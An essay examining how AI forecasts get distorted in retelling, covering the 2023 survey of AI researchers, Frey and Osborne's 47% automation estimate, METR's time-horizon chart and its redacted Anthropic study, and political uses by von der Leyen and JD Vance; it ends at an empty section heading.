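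The 5% figure is the median of the respondents' estimates. 58% of respondents gave 5% or more, 38% gave at least 10%, and the mean was 9%. The median doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction or that researchers agree on a 5% risk.

Three further questions asked directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each respondent saw only one of them.

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
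|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was higher, probably because a specific cause is easier to imagine. The same thing happened in 2022, when the medians were 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances overall.

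That earlier result became famous. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times that a survey had asked over 700 researchers about AI risk, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. Over 700 people took the survey as a whole, but only 162 answered the question that produced the 10% figure. Another 149 answered the broader question, and their median was half as high.

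Estimates of small risks are especially sensitive to question format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique, cites the institute's experiment on the risk of human extinction by 2100. Members of the public who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the format was "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as a lightning strike, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, or about 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less suggestible because of their quantitative training.

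### The headlines

New Scientist's headline in January 2024 was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". It presents the middle of a very wide range of opinions as a single risk that scientists have measured, and omits the assumption that HLMI gets built. VentureBeat's headline, "Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks", continued with "in 20 years", although 2047 was 23 years away. As with *AI 2027*, the condition, here "if science continues undisrupted", appears in the body of the article but not in the headline.

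The headline uses the HLMI date and doesn't mention 2116, so readers could not tell that a similar question in the same survey had produced a date 69 years later. The paper's abstract gives both dates, and AI Impacts wrote in a popular summary that the two questions "got very different answers". The summary described the change since 2022 as "1-5 decades", a range that covers both questions.

The abstract leaves out another part of the definition. HLMI requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply" than people, but the abstract mentions only machines "outperforming humans in every possible task". VentureBeat's headline and the RAND review's description of HLMI also omit the cost requirement. Machines that outperformed people at every task but cost ten times as much would meet the milestone in the abstract but not the one in the questionnaire.

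TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's lead author, also exaggerated how much researchers agree. It said that although their views vary widely, "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70% thought society should give such research more priority than it does now. The abstract calls this "broad agreement", which is already generous given that 30% did not share that view.

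In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace wrote that various misunderstandings of her surveys' method had spread, perhaps partly because the post about the 2022 survey was so terse.

### RAND's account of the 2116 date

Policymakers are more likely to see these figures in a review such as the one Sarma and colleagues wrote for RAND, published in April 2026. Unlike most headlines, the review gives both dates, in the first paragraph of its summary. But it wrongly adds that the estimate for full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents were asked when machines "could be built" to do every occupation, and were explicitly told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

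The survey did not measure how long the economy will take to absorb human-level AI, because respondents were asked to leave deployment out. A policymaker who takes 2047 as the date for capability and 2116 as the date for deployment would wrongly conclude that AI researchers expect this to take about 70 years, and that governments can prepare for job losses less urgently.

The error could have arisen because the review separates capability, deployment and social transformation into stages, and a very late date for "full automation of labour" looks as if it belongs to a later stage. The preprint also suggested that some respondents might have taken the question to require adoption, "contrary to the question wording", but the journal version, which RAND cites, no longer includes this guess. Sarma and colleagues say that the language models drafting their review sometimes conflated distinct concepts.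 They also say they checked every reference against its source, but checking that a source exists and contains the right dates would not have caught this mistake, since both dates are correct.

The review also makes the survey look newer than it is. It cites the journal version from 2025 and describes the 13-year shift as a change from a survey "conducted just one year earlier". A reader could easily conclude that researchers gave these answers in 2025, when they gave them in October 2023, before two years of rapid progress. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* now presents the results of a newer survey, from 2024, and has a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought".

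### The panel whose dates assume AGI this century

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

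Both dates depend on a condition. The institute first asked for the chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happened. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, all on that assumption. To remove the condition, one can multiply by 80%:

0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050.

The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the experts' figures of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation puts the median at about 2057 or 2058. This correction is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions, which may come from different respondents. Still, it suggests that dropping the condition makes the experts' forecast seem seven or eight years earlier than it is.

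The institute's own post includes the condition ("conditional on this occurring") in the paragraph with the results but omits it from the heading above, which gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast. A journalist who copied the heading would quote the source accurately but still give readers the wrong median.

The event was also unusual in that panelists had to forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, a way to settle the question when no objective test is available. The post defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote defines it differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

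The institute had already had trouble reporting this type of question in an earlier round, when it asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that AI will progress slowly might still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. After the 2025 critique, the institute changed the report to match the question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly argued that the institute's blog post about a different round had lost nuance found in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter.

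The superforecasters and the AI researchers both gave 2047, but for different milestones and under different conditions, so a reader could mistake the match for confirmation. The superforecasters' milestone excludes physical work, allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, and depends on AGI arriving this century. The researchers' milestone includes every task, requires AI to be cheaper than people, and depends on science continuing without disruption. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), used another definition, asking about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

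A headline about what "AI experts" expect could also refer to groups with very different forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers of 421 forecasters recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, compared with 2047 in the survey of published researchers, which used nearly the same definition. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, but their median predictions for several AI benchmarks in 2025 were close to the results.

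### Where the 47% came from

The most influential number about AI and jobs came from *The Future of Employment*, a working paper that the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne published at Oxford in September 2013. They estimated how many American jobs computers might be able to do, starting from a government database that describes the skills and tasks of 702 occupations.

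Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of the 702 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from examples, on nine features of each occupation, such as the need for manual dexterity, originality, negotiation or caring for others. The classifier gave all 702 occupations a score between 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne called occupations that scored above 0.7 "high risk", and these made up 47% of US employment.

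So the 47% figure is not a probability. A score of 0.95 means that the classifier gave the occupation a 95% probability of belonging with those the researchers had labelled automatable, not that a job has a 95% chance of disappearing.

The total also depends on the cutoff. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 40 clerks score 0.95, 10 drivers score 0.75, 30 cooks score 0.65 and 20 nurses score 0.05. Only the clerks and drivers count as high risk, so the headline figure is 50%. If the cooks scored 0.71 instead, the figure would be 80%.

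Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs computers would actually replace. They left out regulation, political resistance, the cost of machines compared with wages, and how quickly employers adopt technology. They also didn't count the new jobs that technology might create, or the possibility that workers would keep their occupation but do different tasks within it. They gave only a very loose date, writing that the high-risk occupations could be automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

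The labels were a matter of judgement. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked experts in AI and robotics, as well as non-experts, to classify the hand-labelled occupations again. The experts considered fewer of the occupations at risk than the non-experts did. Different labellers could therefore have produced a different training set and a different total.

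### How official reports used it

Governments and international organisations soon used the scores in their own analyses. In November 2015 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, used a version of the method to suggest that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk. The Guardian reported in its headline that robots threatened 15 million jobs. In its annual economic report of February 2016, the White House sorted the American scores by wage and found a median of 0.83 for jobs paying less than $20 an hour. The International Labour Organization estimated the same year that 56% of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries were at high risk over the next decade or two, without the original qualification that the number of years was "unspecified".

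The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* extended the scores to developing countries, where wages are lower and new technology arrives later. It therefore published two sets of figures, one for what was technically possible and a lower one adjusted for slower adoption, a constraint the original estimate had omitted. In a speech that October, the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, used the unadjusted figures when he said that automation threatened 69% of jobs in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia.

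### Why another team got 9%

In a 2016 paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. They started from Frey and Osborne's scores and used the same 70% cutoff, but looked at individual jobs instead of whole occupations. Their estimate was lower because of that change, not because they had found computers to be less capable than Frey and Osborne thought.

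Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score, such as 0.98 for bookkeeping clerks. But in an international survey that asked workers about their tasks, only about a quarter of these clerks could do their work without either teamwork or face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues estimated how each worker's own tasks were related to the risk score, then used this to give each person a new score. Most people do some work that is easy to automate and some that is hard, so the new scores clustered in the middle, and few passed 70%. In a 2017 follow-up, the team calculated that switching from occupations to individual jobs, with other things held equal, lowered the American figure from 38% to 9%.

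A White House report from December 2016 gave both results, saying that estimates of the jobs threatened over the next decade or two ranged from 9% to 47%. This is more honest than quoting one number, but it makes the two look like the lower and upper bounds of a forecast of job losses. Neither team had forecast job losses, and most of the difference came from whether they scored occupations or individual workers.

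Frey and Osborne replied in a 2018 post on the numbers in the debate. They wrote that people had often taken their estimate to imply an employment apocalypse, which they had not meant, and that it concerned only the potential scope of automation. They also defended their method against the 9% estimate, which used personal characteristics such as education and income as well as tasks. They doubted that a worker's qualifications would protect a job that a machine could do. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the point that people in the same occupation do different work. The clarification came nearly five years after the working paper, which had already contained most of the same caveats.

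### Comparing the estimate with employment

Employment figures can test the popular version of the 47% estimate, in which about half of American jobs would disappear within a decade or two. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to nearly 160 million in 2025, so the first decade of data doesn't support that version. This growth doesn't refute the estimate itself, because it is not a forecast of job losses.

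Comparing job growth in high-scoring occupations with growth in the others is a more informative test. In 2021 Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez examined 21 countries for the OECD, using a later measure of automation risk based on workers' tasks. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by about 18% in the occupations at low risk and by about 6% in those at high risk. The ranking therefore partly predicted which occupations would grow slowly, even though the high-risk group as a whole did not shrink. In 2022 Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that people often describe as threatened by automation and found no general acceleration in job losses compared with earlier decades.

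These comparisons mostly cover the years before language models could do much office work, and Frey and Osborne's two-decade period doesn't end until 2033. The comparisons are evidence against those who treated the 47% as a prediction for the 2010s, but they can't establish how the much more capable AI systems of 2026 will affect employment.

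## The chart of AI task lengths and the caveats removed from it

Many recent AI timelines start from test results instead of opinions, particularly from a chart that METR published in March 2025. It plots the length of tasks that successive AI models can complete, and the line rises steeply. METR's researchers attached many caveats to the chart and have repeated them often since.

### How METR builds the chart

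For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take eight hours or more. METR measured these lengths by having skilled professionals do the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeeded. It estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no such times.

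Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and its published figures imply a b close to 1. A 15-minute task is about a quarter of that horizon, so the chance of success is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. A four-hour task is about four times the horizon, so the chance is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

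The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a trend. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days).

Kwa and colleagues also projected that, if the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They called this an 80% interval, but it reflects only the noise in their data. It leaves out future changes in the trend and the differences between test tasks and real work, which they said accounted for most of their uncertainty. A reader who treats the interval as a forecast will therefore be too confident in it.

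### What Kwa said the chart does not mean

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote a note on METR's website about how people were misreading the work. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. The AI usually finishes them much sooner, so the figure does not mean that it can work alone for four hours. Some work is also worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, so an employer cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon.

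The horizons are also imprecise. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, which is three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the original rate. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR gave its central estimates to the minute, which probably made them look more precise than they were. The intervals grew wider as models improved, because the test had too few tasks that were hard for them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

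Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR applied its method to other kinds of tasks and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa put one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

He warned about forecasts built on the chart, pointing to the rate at which doublings speed up in the AI Futures Project's model. Little data exists on this rate, and different values can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

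### How others retold it

In February 2026 Kwa told MIT Technology Review that people hyping AI would strip out the caveats. His colleague Sydney Von Arx told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways, a remark the journalist Derek Thompson later quoted.

Later that month the British radio station Coast FM reported, in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), that METR had found AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. But only the length of the tasks had doubled, and successive doublings in length do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

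Other readers replaced the study's milestone with AGI. Within months of its publication, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that people were treating the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. The study's five-year prediction covers "many software tasks" that take people a month, and it is conditional on the results generalizing to real software work.

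Advocates have made a similar leap more openly. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that promotes careers in AI safety, observed that most real jobs involve ill-defined work with colleagues over days or weeks and that current AI is very bad at it, but wrote that the chart "suggests that's about to change". METR's tasks were well defined and involved no colleagues, so the chart can't show this directly. Kwa and colleagues did find some indirect support. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a limited resource, and found that AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them. However, no task scored above 8, and they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

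Companies and investors have used the chart to judge who is ahead in AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for longer time horizons, and repeats the half-serious claim that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets. Kwa sees no point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, because the measurements are too noisy. The Star's version of the feature, *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), says that some chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and points out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. The article names no companies at that point, so it is hard to tell how much the chart influenced those decisions.

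Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds the same implication, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, in screenshots of the graph that researchers and businesspeople post on X. A screenshot is particularly likely to lose the caveats because it shows the graph without the paper that explains it.

The kind of work and the success rate are important qualifiers that can fit into one sentence, but most of the popular versions leave them out. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) included both in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report, a publication for policymakers. They said that the length of "software engineering and related research tasks" that the best systems complete "with 50% reliability" had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, though the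 sentence has no error bars.

### Objections to the method, and METR's answers

Kwa's main defence is that the slope of the line matters more than any point on it. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o1 model had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. At the past rate, those doublings would take 4.8 years. If METR had overstated the horizon by a factor of two, models would reach a one-month horizon about 0.6 years later, whereas if it had understated the doubling time by a factor of two, they would reach it 4.8 years later.

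An independent check supports the distinction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the slope.

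The choice of tasks affects the slope too. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and recalculated the horizons of existing models (METR, 2026). The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. METR said the change was within the original margin of error and probably reflected a slightly different mix of task difficulty. A journalist who compared the two figures could have reported a sudden acceleration, although no AI model had changed.

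The human times also depend on who does the tasks. On five issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, because the contractors had to learn how it worked. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A "four-hour task" on the chart may therefore take an experienced employee well under an hour, and employers are likely to have that employee in mind.

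### The November 2026 results and the workplace data

On 20 November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. A working month is 167 hours, about 2.6 doublings longer, so at this rate AI would reach it in under ten months, before the original interval starts in 2028. Kwa and colleagues had written that if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, half of the probability would fall in 2027 and early 2028, but they used the slower trend for the dates in their summary.

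A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. Early in 2026, a forecaster calculated the same yearly rate in the post *METR Time Horizons* and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

METR also tested AI models on work that depends on judgement, where they did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The summary's headline limits the gains to verifiable tasks, but the summary wrongly says that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, when the long-run figure was seven months.

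On the same day, Naam compared the chart with work inside AI companies. He calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for flawed tasks and tools. Estimates based on the chart were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

Part of this gap may come from measuring task length by different people's working speeds. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of its own researchers, METR's contractors might need 5 to 18 times as long. The 16 minutes would then become between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours. Naam's chart-based estimate for OpenAI is almost 9 hours, so a gap of about two to seven times would remain. The conversion is rough because it is based on only five software issues. Naam allows for a gap of up to tenfold from differences in expertise and considers the rest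 evidence that real work is messier than the tests.

His claim that the gap is widening is more serious, because a constant gap would only delay the forecasts, while slower growth would undermine them. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which supplied some of his data, also gives figures for success rates closer to 50%. In March its agents completed an estimated 23% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work. By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of tasks needing four to eight hours. Since 35% is higher than the March rate for tasks half as long, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months.

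The 50% time horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon grows slowly if AI fails at some kinds of work regardless of task length. OpenAI's figures suggest that such work exists, since its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for running models. Kwa had already called METR's 80% horizon something of an afterthought, because the fitted curve has too few parameters to capture its top and bottom separately. Naam's criticism therefore applies most strongly to using the chart to predict when AI will be reliable enough to leave unsupervised, and less to the claim that AI is quickly becoming able to do longer tasks some of the time.

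### The redacted study of AI research at Anthropic

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff for a study released on 5 November 2026. Their conclusions were public, including the estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

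Readers can't find the missing information by looking up the original, as they could if a newspaper had dropped a caveat, because the original itself leaves it out. METR had kept the right to disclose when a finding depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR conceded this required more trust than was ideal.

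Infobae's account reports more of the uncertainty than most do. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider overall range, 1.3 to 3, because the index might be misleading. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

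The cause of the speed-up is harder to check than its size. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the speed-up. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

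Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason deserves some weight, since publishing a way to accelerate AI research could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But it may not justify withholding every kind of evidence. OpenAI, for example, has published its agents' monthly success rates, though these reveal less about what drives progress.

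In August, before METR's study came out, Anthropic left a caveat out of the public version of its risk report. The company had set a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

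In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was still well ahead. The difference matters because Anthropic had planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time the threshold was crossed.

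Later accounts of the November study left out more. The summary of a radio programme, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), keeps the qualification "on certain tasks" and says that 80% of the acceleration "could be" due to AI, but omits the range and the redactions. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* includes both in the text, but the heading above them, "AI is now building AI twice as fast", credits AI with the whole speed-up and extends a finding about one company to the entire field.

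METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in this conclusion because its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. Zvi opens *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by stating without qualification that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", and notes only later that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

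People who disagree about the danger have asked for more evidence. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought the study was "missing too much", and METR's own Ajeya Cotra, who is alarmed by the findings, called for far more concrete evidence. For now, companies decide how much access outside evaluators get. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports on demands that at least the US Congress see the full study.

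## What officials and legislators have done with AI forecasts

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Campaigners then used the EU's access-to-documents rules to ask where the forecast had come from. People can rarely trace a line in a political speech back towards its sources.

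### One forecast in a budget speech

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) is mostly an argument for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90% of its money at the start of each budget cycle, and von der Leyen said this left too little room for surprises. AI was her first example. When governments negotiated the current budget, in 2019 and 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", she said. "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

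She did not define human reasoning, give a probability or name a source. "Approach" is weaker than "reach", but she did not say how close AI had to come. "We" could mean the Commission, AI experts or people in general.

The old date, 2050, is also puzzling. In 2020 the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI an even chance by about 2061. Both dates are later than 2050, though they may be for more demanding milestones. If the speech used different milestones for 2050 and "next year", part of the 24-year shift is only apparent. The same was true of the shift newspapers reported for *AI 2027*, because they compared an old mode with a new median.

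Her argument for a flexible budget did not depend on the new date. In her next sentence she said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle, which is a reason for flexibility whether human-level reasoning is one year away or twenty. She also cited storms, floods and heatwaves as reasons for flexibility. Nothing in the speech suggests that the Commission would have proposed a more rigid budget without the forecast.

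### The sources and the scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*, the Commission took about three months to answer. It cited its services' professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

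On 10 November 2025 scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter's opening, in which the signatories write that she had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman and call their claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The opening does not mention Bengio, although he was on the Commission's list and is the only person on it who does not run a company with an interest in high expectations of AI.

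The omission makes the Commission's sources look more one-sided than they were. Including Bengio does not answer the signatories' main complaint, however, because his name supports the sentence only if he forecast something similar. A list of names doesn't show which people forecast 2026, for what milestone or with what probability.

The list may also not show what the speechwriter had read. L'Indipendente reports that the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman because a link in the Commission's reply carried an address associated with ChatGPT. An official may have used the chatbot to find support for the sentence after the request arrived, but someone might equally have saved the link while drafting the speech. If the list was compiled after the request, it would show how the Commission defended the forecast but would not show how the forecast got into the speech.

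Seventy-three scientists asked the European Commission to withdraw a statement they regarded as AI hype (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025), and more than 200 people had signed the request within a week. The signatories came from psychology, sociology and ethics as well as computer science, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. They also wanted the Commission to test companies' claims properly and seek independent scientific advice. They worried that repeating such claims would inflate a financial bubble and make it harder for Commission staff to judge the companies they regulate.

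The Commission did not retract the statement. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports a spokesperson's reply that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," the spokesperson said. This is a fair summary of von der Leyen's argument about budgets, but it is hard to reconcile with "we expect this to happen already next year". She had stated a forecast without evidence, as the scientists said, though the Commission was right that she had not quite said AI would reach human level.

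That distinction soon disappeared from the coverage. MLex wrote that she had claimed AI would "reach human-level reasoning", and a columnist for TechCentral.ie wrote that she had said it "will reach" that level in 2026. The headline of Combs (2025), *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, replaced human-level reasoning with superintelligence, a far higher milestone that the speech does not mention.

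Waiting did not resolve the dispute either, because nobody had defined the milestone. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's Claude model, according to the progressive American news site Common Dreams. A defender of the speech could call such a proof human reasoning and more, while a critic could cite METR's tests from the same month, in which AI models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

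Shrishak, of the ICCL, and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the forecast has shaped policy as well as speeches. They point out that the Commission, in its AI Continent plan, expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also cite the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity in five to seven years and a chatbot for Commission staff that will cost about €7 million over three years. The plan shows that the expectation reached an official policy document, but not that the spending depends on it, since a government might want data centres and a staff chatbot even if AI never got much better.

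### What JD Vance took from AI 2027

Vice President Vance is unusual because he read a forecast in its original form. In May 2025, Ross Douthat interviewed him for a podcast whose previous guest had been Daniel Kokotajlo. In the interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he was worried "about this stuff".

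Vance did not repeat the forecast's timeline. When Douthat asked how likely an economic revolution was during his term, Vance answered that new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. He gave the example of bank tellers, whose jobs people had expected cash machines to eliminate. He accepted Douthat's description of this as a relatively slow pace of change. He worried instead about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, the collapse of cybersecurity, and attacks on communications in space.

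Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* finds Vance's answer complacent. It notes that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half, so the early warnings were wrong mainly about timing. An AI forecast that looks foolish after ten years may likewise look much better after forty. The article also credits Vance with engaging with the subject more than most politicians had.

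Douthat also asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The same dilemma is central to *AI 2027*, but American officials had been discussing competition with China long before it came out, so his answer doesn't show that the scenario influenced him. The interview suggests that he took the scenario seriously enough to pay attention to it, but disagreed with it about speed or set that part aside. No one has linked any later decision to his reading of it. Kokotajlo told Axios in 2026 that it was still worth recommending good policy to an audience that was "probably not going to listen".

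### The Biden White House and trend lines

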